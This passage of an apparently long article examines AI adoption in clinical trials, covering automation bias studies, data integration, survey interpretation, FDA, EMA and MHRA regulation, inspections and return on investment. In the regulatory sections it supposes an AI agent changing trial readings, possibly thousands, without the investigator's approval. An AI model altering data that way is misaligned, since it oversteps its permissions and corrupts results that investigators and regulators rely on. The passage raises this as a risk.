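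A tool can't take responsibility for a decision, even if it has all four qualities. Christian Baber, the Alliance's chief portfolio officer, told R&D World that scientists don't want to give up agency completely, and can't in regulatory submissions. Someone at the sponsor still has to answer for the figures in the final report, such as the number of hospital stays.

### Too little trust and too much

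The poll's wording implies that people trust AI too little. Low trust is a barrier worth removing only if the tool deserves more trust than it gets. In the heart failure example, the same doctor could easily waste time rechecking all 160 easy stays and let ten errors into the results by accepting the model's answers on the other 40.

Experiments in medicine show that people readily accept wrong advice from a computer, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded only 19.8% correctly and the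 most experienced 45.5%.

Explanations may not solve this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians identified the cause correctly 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the researchers also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two losses could be due to chance.

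Both experiments used test cases, so mistakes harmed nobody, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. But wrong suggestions were common in the mammography study, and a reviewer who sees one error in every 200 suggestions might be even less likely to notice it.

This matters because many companies rely on human review to catch AI's mistakes. In a survey commissioned by the trial software company Medidata (2026), 63% of respondents required human oversight. If the doctors reviewing the 40 difficult stays accepted half of the model's wrong answers, five errors would remain after review. A sponsor could measure this by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many its reviewers catch.

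*ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can’t Agree Who Is Responsible* (Pennic, 2026) reports that only 23% of healthcare leaders completely trust AI's accuracy. ABBYY sells document-processing software, and its study was about healthcare rather than clinical trials. Complete trust would be a poor goal for a sponsor, because its staff need to know which outputs they can accept quickly and which they should check.

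### Integration with existing systems

A trial's records are spread across systems that different organisations bought for different purposes. The hospital keeps electronic health records, and site staff copy the details the protocol requires into the sponsor's trial database. The sponsor's safety department records serious side effects in another system, and a document system holds the protocol, approvals and correspondence.

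When a participant goes into hospital with worsening heart failure, the same event might appear like this:

| System | Identifier | Date | Creatinine (a kidney test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital record | Patient 4471920 | Admitted 03/04/2026 | 133 µmol/L |
| Trial database | Participant 012-034 | Admitted 3 April 2026 | 1.5 mg/dL |
| Safety system | Case GB-00871 | Symptoms began 1 April 2026 | "Raised" |

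The two creatinine values are the same result in different units. Software with American settings would read the hospital's date as 4 March. The safety report has an earlier date because it records when the symptoms started. An AI tool that checks whether the sponsor has logged every serious side effect needs to recognise that all three records describe one event. Otherwise it might count two hospital stays, or send the site a query about a safety report that already exists.

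The sponsor can't fix this by using the hospital number everywhere, because participants have separate codes to keep the sponsor from learning who they are. The hospital keeps the list that connects the codes to names. An AI tool running at the hospital could use this list, but one running at the sponsor normally couldn't.

Integration also takes more work as the number of systems grows. Linking every pair of *n* systems takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, so four systems need six and ten need 45. If the systems share a format, each needs only one translation, so ten systems need ten. This is the practical reason for shared vocabularies such as the Alliance's Pharma General Ontology, although a company still has to translate its older databases.

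When systems aren't connected, people have to retype data from one into another. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Medidata Report Finds Early AI Adopters Pulling Ahead on Clinical Trial Timelines* (2026), Samir Jain, a vice president at Medidata, says he has read that manual copying and its consequences, such as checking and data queries, account for upwards of 20% of a trial's cost. Jain doesn't name the source, and Medidata had just launched a connection to the site software company CRIO that removes the need for retyping. Still, he seems right to include checking and queries, since one mistyped blood pressure reading can take up the time of a nurse, a data manager and an investigator.

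New digital tools can make the problem worse. Matt Bonam of Evinova, which sells digital tools for trials, told the Congress about a heart failure study that ended up with six apps and six portals for sites. According to Schell, who moderated the session, Bonam explained that companies tend to add digital tools after they have designed the study. If a study had 40 sites with five staff each, six portals would mean 1,200 user accounts. An AI tool with its own portal would add another 200, even if it worked perfectly.

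Bonam's example comes from one study, and his company benefits if sponsors plan their digital tools earlier. But Astrid Scherer, a speaker from Bayer, made a similar point about sponsors in general. Scherer thinks they have more systems, data and dashboards than ever but haven't connected them in ways that simplify work for sites and study teams.

### Data quality and availability

Connecting two databases doesn't correct the errors in them. Missing entries are the most obvious problem, but inconsistent recording can be harder to detect. For example, nurses at one hospital might note ankle swelling at every visit, while nurses at another note it only when it is severe. A model trained on both sets of records would learn that swelling is rare at the second hospital, and adding more records from that hospital would reinforce the mistake.

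Good data may also be unavailable. A sponsor may hold thousands of patients' results from earlier trials, but the patients' consent forms may not allow the sponsor to train a model on those results. For a rare disease, most of the useful data may belong to a competitor. Companies also need the right to put published research into AI systems. In the Alliance's Boston poll, 38% of respondents said their organisation's copyright and licensing policies were unclear or not enforced.

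Data got a far larger share of the vote in the Alliance's April poll, where 59% said their companies needed to prioritise data quality and accessibility, according to PharmiWeb. Another 22% chose AI adoption and change management. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks sponsored that poll, which covered drug research and development in general, and the question was about priorities rather than barriers. Someone could consider distrust the biggest barrier to AI and still put data first, because better data would make the tools more trustworthy.

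The 16.5% in the May poll is hard to interpret for the same reason. A respondent whose tool failed because records were missing could reasonably have blamed data, trust or integration. Data quality was the leading barrier to returns on AI in the ABBYY study, but those respondents worked in healthcare, where many records are collected for routine care rather than research.

### Skills and willingness to use the tools

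Only 10.3% chose lack of skills. In the Alliance's survey of laboratories, 34% named it as the main obstacle to adopting AI, up from 23% in 2024, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *AI adoption in life science labs faces a growing skills barrier*. The Alliance's release on the Boston conference, however, describes the 34% as people who cited a skills shortage as "a barrier". If respondents could cite several barriers, the figure isn't comparable with the 10.3%. The London audience had also chosen to attend a technology conference, so it may have had more AI skills than most people who work on trials.

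A sponsor can hire a vendor to build a model and connect it to a database, but the ability to check the vendor's claims is harder to buy. In the heart failure example, someone at the sponsor has to ask whether the 95% accuracy applies to patients with lung disease. This requires knowledge of heart failure and statistics, but not programming.

Staff who have the skills to use an AI tool may still not use it. At the Congress's opening plenary, Jenn Embury of the consultancy Astrix argued that technology projects usually fail because people don't adopt the software, and rarely because it doesn't work. According to Schell, Embury joked about users who admit, when their boss can't hear, that they ignore the new software and still use Excel. Embury also distinguished training from change management, the wider work of helping people adopt new ways of working. For example, a data manager might know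 how to use an AI tool but prefer a spreadsheet because the tool adds a step.

Johannes Streffer of Lundbeck worried that staff would see AI as an extra burden and not adopt it. Staff have to spend time learning a tool before it saves them any, and they are often already overworked. Streffer placed much of the responsibility for this on leaders. The moderator, Adama Ibrahim, formerly of Novo Nordisk, thought the industry's problem was slow decision-making, which she called "decision latency", rather than data, technology or people.

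The speakers were drawing on experience, and Schell's account includes no data on how often projects fail for these reasons. Bain provides some supporting evidence, having found that sponsors and CROs that redesigned roles and workflows around AI reported the greatest gains. However, well-run companies may be more likely both to redesign their work and to get good results from new software. Bain also advises companies on this kind of redesign.

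The poll didn't include poor adoption as an answer. Anyone Embury had persuaded that morning or the day before would have had to choose something else, perhaps skills or trust, so the low vote for skills doesn't contradict the plenary.

### Why other surveys produce different rankings

The research firm Everest Group surveyed 200 senior decision-makers at drug companies, biotechs and CROs for Medidata. Integration complexity was a barrier for 79.5% of them, model accuracy for 77.5% and weak data foundations for 75%. The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to name or rate several barriers, whereas the Alliance asked only for the biggest one.

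The same people can give opposite rankings in the two formats. Imagine 100 respondents in three groups:

- 40 consider trust the biggest barrier, but also have trouble with integration.
- 35 consider data quality the biggest barrier, but also have trouble with integration.
- 25 have trouble only with integration.

| Barrier | "Choose the biggest" | "Choose all that apply" |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | 40% |
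| Data quality | 35% | 35% |
| Integration | 25% | 100% |

Integration ranks last in one column and first in the other because the two surveys used different question formats. A question that allows several answers measures how widespread a problem is, while a single-choice question measures how often it outranks the others. The results are compatible, since nearly every company could have some difficulty with integration even if more of them would pick trust than integration as their most serious problem.

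Medidata's ranking also rests on small differences. With 200 respondents, the percentages correspond to 159 people for integration, 155 for accuracy and 150 for data, so four different answers could have tied integration with accuracy. The categories don't match the Alliance's either, because model accuracy is only one part of trust. A respondent might distrust an accurate tool because nobody can trace its output.

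According to Medidata's *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (2026), data integration and standardisation was also the most common current use of AI, at 69.5%. Many companies are therefore using AI to help solve the integration problem. A language model can suggest that "creat." in one database and "serum creatinine" in another are the same test, but someone needs to confirm the match before the sponsor relies on it.

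Medidata sells software that connects trial data, and its summary of the survey favors such products. On the web page for Medidata's *The State of AI In Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), the company's chief strategy officer, Lisa Moneymaker, describes a performance gap between companies that are scaling AI and those "stalled by legacy infrastructure". But the published comparison divides respondents by whether they had more than 18 months' experience with AI, not by their infrastructure. The experienced group had only about 37 people, who may have done better because they had more money or chose easier tasks.

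Half of respondents to the Alliance's Boston poll named the lack of shared verification standards as the biggest barrier to adopting AI agents. This barrier is closely related to trust, because if every vendor tests its agent on different data, a sponsor can't tell whether an agent with 97% accuracy is better than one with 93%. A shared standard could require vendors to test their agents on the same trial records, with known errors, and to report results for difficult groups of patients separately. The Alliance used the poll to recruit founding members for its project on agents, which aims to shape such standards.

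Attwood (2026), in *AI life sciences adoption hampered by business processes, survey finds*, reported on another survey, from September 2026, which found that healthcare and life sciences organisations were struggling to fit AI into existing business processes. The story is probably based on a survey on the same subject that Camunda released four days earlier. Camunda sells software for automating and redesigning business processes.

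According to Camunda's *Millionenschäden* (2026), the German version of the release, the research firm Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 people involved in decisions about automation and AI at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the US, the UK, Germany and France. Sapio surveyed employees separately, and Camunda's *The AI Process Gap* gives the combined total as 6,000. The release presents the results for companies in general, so they shouldn't be read as figures for drug companies.

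The main finding was that 72% of organisations reported AI failures related to their processes. Petersen (2026), in *The Data Says It*, writes that process problems "contributed to" these failures, while the report's web page uses the stronger word "caused". Either way, the figure doesn't rank processes against other barriers. A company whose project failed because of an inaccurate model, bad data and a clumsy approval procedure could be counted in the 72%.

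The employees' answers are more useful for judging Embury's argument about adoption. Of those surveyed, 69% said their employer hadn't fully consulted them about how AI would support their daily work, and 41% had used AI only to meet internal targets for its use. A sponsor that counts logins could mistake such use for successful adoption. Another 44% figure covers employees who had overridden AI output by hand because the underlying process was badly set up. Careful reviewers should override wrong answers, so a sponsor would need to know how often the staff were right before treating these overrides as a lack of trust.

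## How regulators assess AI used in clinical trials

In the Pistoia Alliance poll, 20.7% of respondents named regulatory and legal complexities as the biggest barrier to AI in trials. Drug regulators look mainly at how the sponsor uses an AI tool's output rather than applying one test to every tool, so a language model that needs almost no evidence in one trial might need months of testing in another. The sponsor also has to work out which documents apply. The binding rules mostly cover trial software in general, and most documents specifically about AI in medicines are drafts or advice.

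### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI used only to make a company more efficient, such as by managing internal workflows, allocating resources or drafting submissions, provided this doesn't affect patient safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study's results. A tool that plans which hospitals the sponsor's staff will visit next month would normally be excluded, but it might be covered if it also decided which safety reports those staff read.

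Even a final version of the guidance wouldn't be binding. The FDA uses "should" in its guidance to mark recommendations, and a sponsor can take a different approach if that approach complies with the underlying law. The sponsor would still have to persuade the FDA's reviewers that its evidence was good enough.

The guidance was still a draft 21 months after publication, according to Clinical Leader's *The New Clinical Trial Regulatory Landscape Balances Speed, Quality, and Compliance*, a column from 19 October 2026. A web page from the FDA (2026), dated 16 November, says that federal agencies have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order. The page presents this as a new name for the same technology, so it doesn't change which tools the draft covers. RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward* reports that the change applies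 to the agency's policy documents as well as its websites and letters. Anyone checking for a final version of the guidance now needs to search for both terms.

### The seven steps

The FDA's procedure is meant to establish a model's *credibility*, which is trust, backed by evidence, in its performance for a particular *context of use*. The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering a specific question, so a model can be credible for one use and not for another.

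The FDA illustrates the first three steps with an invented product, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. Some turned out to be at low risk, and the sponsor now wants an AI model to identify such people so that they can go home. The seven steps are:

1. **Define the question.** Here, the sponsor wants to know which participants are at low enough risk to do without hospital monitoring.
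2. **Define the context of use.** The model will predict each participant's risk from their characteristics and laboratory results before treatment. It alone will decide who goes home.
3. **Assess the model risk.** The sponsor considers how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. **Write a plan** for showing that the model is credible in this context of use.
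5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Report the results**, including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate** for the context of use.

The third step is to assess model risk, which the FDA divides into *model influence* and *decision consequence*. Drug A's model has high influence because nothing else informs the decision. The consequence is also high because a participant could have the reaction at home, where they may not get the right treatment in time. Model risk is therefore high.

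In the FDA's other example, a factory uses AI to check from images whether vials of Drug B contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence of a mistake is again high. But the factory also independently measures a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

A hypothetical example shows why Drug A's model needs strong evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants will have the reaction. The model correctly labels 96% of them high risk and 60% of the other 950 low risk. On that basis, 572 people would go home, and 570 of them would be fine. The sponsor could truthfully report that more than 99.6% of the model's "low risk" labels were right, but two people would have a life-threatening reaction away from the hospital.

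### Showing that a model is credible

The plan in the fourth step describes the model's inputs, outputs and structure, the data the developers used to train and adjust it, and how they labelled those data. It also covers the final test, which should use separate data, such as data from a different trial or health system. The FDA may request very little of this information for a low-risk model, and all of it and more for a high-risk model.

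If a person will work with the model, the FDA wants the sponsor to test the two together. One way to make Drug A's model safer is to have a doctor check each recommendation to send a participant home. But the doctor might simply agree with the model, as many radiologists did with the wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, and a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal this.

The FDA also wants confidence intervals for every measure of performance. These can be wide when the event is rare. If the model catches all *n* reactions in its test data, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

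3 / *n*

If an AI tool misses none of 50 reactions, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 reactions without a miss, and a sponsor is unlikely to have that many life-threatening reactions to a drug it is still testing.

The draft sets no pass mark, so a sponsor can't tell from it whether 50 out of 50 would be enough. The FDA deliberately stops both examples after the third step because the right tests depend on the details of each drug programme. That is reasonable, since no single miss rate would suit both Drug A and a tool that codes hip pain. But a sponsor can follow the first three steps correctly, conclude that its model is high risk, and still not know how good the model has to be.

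The FDA lists several options for a sponsor whose model falls short. The sponsor can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce safeguards, try a different kind of model, or change or abandon the planned use. For example, Drug A's sponsor could keep every participant in hospital and use the model only to decide whom the nurses check most often.

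A model can lose credibility if its accuracy falls, which can happen when new patients differ from those in its training data (the FDA calls this data drift) or when someone changes the model. The draft's advice on monitoring such changes focuses on manufacturing. In a trial, a vendor might update its language model after the old version has classified the first 100 of 200 hospital stays. The sponsor would then need to show that the two versions' results were comparable, perhaps by running both on the same stays.

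### Which of the poll's tasks the draft covers

The FDA hasn't classified the poll's five tasks. The table applies the FDA's scope rule to each, and most can be either in or out of scope.

| Poll answer | Share | Probably outside the draft | Probably inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data, data analysis and insight generation | 48.3% | Putting data queries in order for staff to answer | Deciding which hospital stays count as heart failure |
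| Sourcing and engaging patients | 22.2% | Listing patients whose charts staff will check | Deciding alone that a patient can safely join |
| Preparing regulatory submissions | 15.6% | Drafting text from finished tables | Producing a new analysis of the drug's effect |
| Digital twins as controls | 12.4% | Comparing possible trial designs internally | Estimating the drug's effect in the trial |
| Selecting investigator sites | 1.6% | Forecasting enrolment | Choosing sites in a way that makes the results less reliable |

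Digital twins most clearly fall within the FDA's procedure, because their predictions become part of the evidence about the drug. Europe's regulator approved such a method for a defined use in its opinion on PROCOVA. Drafting and site selection most clearly fall outside the procedure, but together they received only 17.2% of the vote. Most respondents therefore chose tasks that could bring their companies within the FDA's procedure.

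It is especially hard to tell whether the draft guidance covers AI tools for data cleaning. The answer may depend less on the software than on which human checks the sponsor drops. If a sponsor stops all its other checks because it has an error detector, every error the detector misses stays in the results, even though the tool only raises flags and staff decide what to do about each one. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

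Uses of AI that the draft does not cover must still comply with other rules. A sponsor is responsible for a false statement in a submission, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

### Ten principles for the US and Europe

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles. In shortened form, EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) asks companies to:

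1. develop and use AI in line with ethical, human-centred values;
2. match testing, safeguards and oversight to the context of use and the model risk;
3. follow the relevant legal, ethical, technical, scientific, cybersecurity and regulatory standards;
4. define the context of use clearly;
5. involve experts in both the technology and the job it will do;
6. document data sources, processing and analytical decisions so that others can verify them, and protect sensitive data;
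7. follow good design and software practice, use suitable data, and consider how well people can interpret and explain the model;
8. test the complete system, including how people interact with it;
9. monitor the system and re-evaluate it periodically;
10. give users and patients clear information about its use, performance and limitations.

Several of these match the FDA's draft closely, including the terms "context of use" and "model risk", so a sponsor that applies to both agencies can organise much of its evidence in the same way. The tenth principle adds something for participants, since someone in the Drug A trial would presumably want to know that software had decided to send them home, and how often it was wrong. The FDA left the protection of participants out of its draft, but the agency's other rules cover it.

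The principles are too general to settle a disagreement. For example, a sponsor and an inspector could agree that testing should match the risk but disagree about whether a tool needed 200 test cases or 2,000. The two agencies present the principles as a foundation for more detailed good practice. At a conference in June, their officials said international collaboration was influencing AI policy, according to RAPS's *DIA*.

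### Advice and rules in the EU

The EMA's reflection paper on AI, adopted in 2024, is more detailed and separates AI that poses a high risk to patients from AI that has a high impact on regulatory decisions. Drug A's model would be an example of the first. A digital twin might never affect anyone's care, but it could have a high regulatory impact by making an ineffective drug look effective.

For late-stage trials, the EMA expects the sponsor to fix the model in advance, prevent it from learning from the trial's data, and consult regulators before changing it. Otherwise staff could, even unintentionally, adjust the model until the drug looked better. Clinical Leader's columnists also list human oversight, bias and whether a model works beyond its original data among the EMA's concerns. The EMA's paper is advice rather than law. In June 2026, RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported that EMA researchers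 had published a list of research priorities for AI in medicines.

The new version of Good Clinical Practice, E6(R3), has more immediate force. It has no chapter on AI, but it covers the trials in which sponsors use AI. Under its risk-based approach, dosing errors, consent failures and missing data on the main outcome deserve more attention than minor paperwork errors. A sponsor could reasonably apply the same priorities to its AI tools and spend far more time testing one that classifies hospital stays than one that formats reports.

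Under E6(R3), a sponsor shouldn't change data that an investigator or participant has entered unless the change is justified, the investigator has agreed in advance and the sponsor documents it. So if an AI agent working for the sponsor finds a systolic blood pressure of 12, it can draft a query, but it shouldn't change the reading to 120 just because 120 is more plausible.

The EMA also has a guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in trials, which took effect in 2023. It covers software testing, access controls and records of changes. It applies to AI used to recruit participants, determine eligibility, code medical events, handle data queries and classify outcomes. A European inspector could therefore ask for evidence about a recruitment tool that falls outside the FDA's draft.

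It is less certain how far the EU AI Act, a general law from 2024, applies to AI in clinical trials. The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A digital twin that a sponsor builds for its own research could qualify, but a general-purpose language model wasn't developed solely for research. The exemption is less clear for trial software that a vendor sells to many sponsors.

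Losing the exemption wouldn't automatically make a tool "high-risk" under the AI Act. Some AI medical devices are high-risk, so the classification is much more likely to be an issue for a tool that decides how doctors should monitor patients than for one that drafts data queries. The FDA's draft also doesn't settle whether a given model is a medical device. The AI Act's obligations start in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems, so sponsors can't be sure the dates in the original text will apply.

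More changes may come from a draft EU law that, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Clinical trials with medicinal products*, would amend the Clinical Trials Regulation to simplify requirements, including how sponsors apply for approval. That would help respondents who complained about the number of rules, but it wouldn't specify how accurate an AI model has to be.

### The United Kingdom

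The trial regulations that came fully into force in April 2026 apply whether or not a sponsor uses AI, and they don't create a separate approval for AI tools. In an MHRA press release (2026), Matt Westmore, who runs the Health Research Authority, called them the largest overhaul of trial legislation for a generation. He expects them to speed up approvals by removing unnecessary burdens on researchers. This may help sponsors start trials sooner, but they still have to justify any AI they use to produce the results.

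The MHRA's position in 2024 was that AI wouldn't change the questions it asks companies, according to Pink Sheet's *UK's MHRA To Use AI In Regulatory Review Process & RWD Analysis*. The sponsor of the heart failure tablet already knows it must show that the drug works and that the data are reliable, but it may need a new kind of evidence if it uses AI. When doctors classify hospital stays, the sponsor can describe their qualifications and how often they agree, whereas for a language model it needs test results, version numbers and a plan for updates.

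More specific material may be on its way. The MHRA published its Strategy 2030 on 14 October 2026, two weeks after the September deadline in its *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency MHRA economic growth goals*. pharmaphorum's *MHRA lays out its thinking on AI and medicines regulation* (2026) lists three promises that matter here:

- The MHRA will publish an AI Medicines Development Action Plan in 2027.
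- It will give scientific advice in 45 days, down from 90.
- It will make its initial assessment of qualifying phase 1 trials in 14 days, half the current target.

The 2027 document is an action plan, not guidance, so a sponsor designing a trial now can't assume it will contain test standards. The MHRA is also still collecting evidence on some of the underlying problems. Business Quarter's *MHRA probes AI use in medicines safety* (2026) describes a consultation, open until 22 December, on how companies use AI to assess whether medicines are safe. The consultation covers barriers to testing models and obtaining data, and the MHRA will use the answers to inform a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new methods.

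Britain may already have some guidance on AI in trials. A conference notice in Clinical Trials Arena advertised a talk by James Pound of the MHRA on the early implementation of such guidance. The notice doesn't name the document, so it would help sponsors to ask the agency what it currently applies.

### What inspectors find

Regulators can also examine AI after a trial has started. The main purpose of an inspection is to check that the trial follows its authorisation, its protocol, the law and good clinical practice (GCP), according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Inspection of clinical trials (GCP inspection)* (2025).

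Lisbeth Bregnhøj, the Danish inspector on the London panel, has helped write some of the standards that inspectors use. A speaker biography from DIA, an association for people who develop medicines, lists Bregnhøj as a member of the group behind the EU guideline on computerised systems and of the group drafting E6(R3). In a talk at the Congress, Bregnhøj discussed the growing scrutiny of AI and listed common inspection findings. Schell reported three of them: inadequate risk assessments, sponsors changing data without the investigator's approval, and weak controls on audit trails.

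Schell doesn't say how often inspectors found each problem or whether any of the cases involved AI. The concerns are older than today's AI tools. In *Digital Tools in Clinical Trials*, Bregnhøj's colleague Alstrup (2021) listed data changes and audit trails among the areas that inspectors commonly examine, along with software validation, access rights, backups and security. A company that handles these well for ordinary software already has much of what it needs for AI.

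A risk assessment has to address the specific use of the AI. For the model that classifies hospital stays, it has to cover the model's weakness with lung disease as well as its overall accuracy.

An AI agent with access to a trial's database could change thousands of readings in an afternoon without the investigator's approval, doing far more damage than a person who "corrects" a few odd ones. That approval matters because the sponsor has a financial interest in the result. Citeline's *Are Trial Sponsors Treading On Investigators’ Toes In Decentralized Trials?* describes Danish regulators' concern about confusion between the responsibilities of sponsors and investigators in trials that participants partly complete from home. AI could add to that confusion if a sponsor's software in effect decided which patients a hospital enrolled.

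An audit trail needs to show what the software did and what people did. The table compares two possible records of the same correction.

| Detail | Weak record | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 12 to 120 | 12 to 120 |
| Reason | "Data cleaning" | Typing error; the clinic notes show 120 |
| Who found the problem | Blank | AI tool, version 2.3 |
| Who made the change | "System" | Site nurse |
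| Who approved it | Blank | Investigator, 4 June, 10:42 |

An inspector couldn't tell from the first record whether anyone had looked at the patient's notes. The version number in the second record would also help the sponsor find other affected entries if it later discovered a fault in the tool.

### When to contact a regulator early

Upton told Proch that companies should engage regulators early and not treat them as "a final hurdle". The FDA similarly recommends that sponsors discuss the model risk and the test plan with the agency before they run the tests. At a minimum, the sponsor should bring its answers to the first three steps and a list of proposed tests, and it can provide details after the agency responds.

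The best argument for asking the FDA first is that some mistakes can't be corrected after a trial. If the FDA rejects a model's classification of hospital stays, doctors can reclassify them from the notes, but if it rejects a digital twin that replaced the control group, the sponsor can't add randomised control patients to a finished trial. Drug A's sponsor has an even stronger reason to ask first, because participants could die if it has misjudged the risk.

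Seeking early advice can also delay a project. Suppose a sponsor has to wait for advice before starting, and a rejected plan would set it back 300 days. If the advice reliably prevented rejection, a 90-day wait would save time on average only if the chance of rejection was above 30%. With a 45-day wait, the threshold would be 15%. The MHRA's promise to halve its advice time could therefore make consultation worthwhile for many more projects. A sponsor that can do other work while it waits would lose even less time.

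Sponsors may find it hard to know whom to ask, because besides its formal meetings the FDA lists separate programmes for AI in trial design, complex new designs, digital health technologies, and tools that several drug developers might use. A sponsor working in several countries may also get different answers from different agencies.

Advice can lose its value if the agency's staff or priorities change. In 2025, biotech executives complained that the FDA had reversed plans it had agreed to. By July 2026, commissioner Marty Makary, a strong supporter of AI, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said AI remained a top priority. But Bilodeau also quotes Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as a contact for the draft guidance, as saying it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide work. A sponsor should at least get any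 agreement in writing.

Early contact with a regulator makes most sense when an error could harm participants or ruin the trial's main result. Sponsors have little reason to consult an agency about a forecast of how many patients a hospital will enrol.

### What is settled and what is missing

By early December 2026, the main documents had very different standing:

| Document | Status | What it offers a sponsor that uses AI |
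|---|---|---|
| E6(R3), principles and first annex | In effect in the EU since July 2025 | General standards for trials, including limits on changing data |
| E6(R3), second annex | Agreed in June 2026; takes effect in the EU in January 2027 | Standards for trials that use remote visits or ordinary health records |
| EU guideline on computerised systems | In effect since 2023 | Expectations for testing software and recording changes |
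| UK trial regulations | Fully in force since April 2026 | General legal requirements for trials |
| EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages | An exemption for some research tools and strict rules for some medical devices |
| EMA reflection paper | Final, but advisory | The agency's views on AI throughout a medicine's life |
| Joint EMA and FDA principles | Final, but advisory | Shared terms and general aims |
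| FDA guidance on AI | Still a draft in October 2026 | A seven-step procedure for assessing a model |
| Changes to the EU Clinical Trials Regulation | Proposed | Possibly simpler applications |
| MHRA action plan on AI | Promised for 2027 | Unknown |

The rules inspectors can enforce today mostly cover good records, tested software and clear responsibilities. They already prohibit an AI agent from correcting a site's data without recording the change.

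The largest gap in the guidance is how much evidence is enough. Neither the FDA's draft nor the joint principles includes accuracy levels for common tasks such as medical coding or classifying outcomes. Regulators have good reasons to avoid a universal threshold, but they could publish completed examples with the test results and the agency's decision. Sponsors would learn far more from an extended version of the Drug A example, with numbers, than from another list of principles.

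Sponsors also have no way to get a single decision on a model that covers several countries. The joint principles give the EMA and the FDA a common vocabulary, but they don't oblige either agency to accept a model because the other has. A company could do everything the FDA recommended and still have to run further tests for the EMA.

### Are regulators "ready to embrace AI"?

In the Pistoia Alliance press release, Upton said a recurring message at the Congress was that regulators were "ready to embrace AI". Upton was more cautious in July, telling Proch that the panel had shown the agencies were "not opposed to AI" but wanted its use to be safe, controlled and explainable. A regulator could agree with the second statement and still seriously doubt most of the AI tools it sees. The release quotes none of the three regulators, although Upton also credited the panel with warning that speed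 without control isn't enough when patient safety is at stake.

There is good evidence that regulators will consider AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports that the agency's drug centre dealt with more than 500 submissions containing AI components between 2016 and 2023. That figure doesn't show how often the AI influenced a decision or how often the FDA found it adequate. In the joint principles, the two agencies also say they expect AI to shorten the time it takes to bring drugs to market and to reduce animal testing.

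It is less convincing to call the rules "ready". The FDA had left its main guidance in draft for at least 21 months, and Britain's plan is due next year. The agencies seem willing to assess AI case by case, which may be enough for a large company with a regulatory department and time for meetings, but a small company that wants to know in advance whether its model will pass still has very little to go on.

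## Return on investment from AI in trials

In the Pistoia Alliance poll, 41.5% of respondents saw early but unproven signs of a return on investment from AI in clinical development, and 23.4% expected a return but hadn't yet seen one. Another 22.7% reported clear, measurable cost savings, 7.6% had no clear return and 4.9% weren't using AI in this area. Excluding non-users, the share reporting clear savings was 23.9%.

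### Do the answers form a scale?

The answers range from no use of AI to proven savings, but they overlap. Someone who is still waiting for an expected return also has "no clear ROI to date", and so does someone who has seen early but unproven signs of one. These answers differ mainly in optimism, so two colleagues looking at the same results could easily choose different ones.

Several of the poll's answers can also apply to one large company. It may have cut the cost of coding side effects, be waiting for results from a recruitment tool and have abandoned a project on site selection. The Alliance asked about the organisation's overall experience, so an employee of that company had to average the three projects or pick one.

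The poll had no answer option for a loss. A company that spent $2 million on a tool that never worked would have a clear, negative ROI, but the closest answer was "no clear ROI to date". Some respondents who chose clear savings may also have lost money, because a project can cost more than it saves.

### Calculating ROI for one trial

The usual formula is

ROI = (financial benefit − total cost) / total cost

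Suppose the sponsor of the heart failure trial buys an AI tool that checks the data and drafts data queries. Its costs, which are invented for this example, are:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Licence | $200,000 |
| Integration with the trial database | $120,000 |
| Testing the tool and checking its output | $130,000 |
| Staff training | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$500,000** |

The tool saves 10,000 hours of staff time, worth $750,000 at $75 an hour. The ROI appears to be 50%. But the sponsor gets that $750,000 only if it spends less on staff.

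| What happens to the 10,000 hours | Financial benefit | ROI |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor cuts its spending on staff by the full amount | $750,000 | 50% |
| It pays for 4,000 fewer contractor hours, and employees absorb the rest | $300,000 | −40% |
| Spending and the finishing date stay the same | $0 | −100% |
| Spending stays the same, but the trial finishes a week earlier, which is worth $600,000 | $600,000 | 20% |

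In the second case, the sponsor has lost $200,000, yet its staff could truthfully have chosen "clear, measurable cost savings" in the poll. In the third, employees might use the saved time to investigate a site with strange blood pressure readings. That could be worth a lot to the trial, but the sponsor can't also count those hours as a cut in its wage bill.

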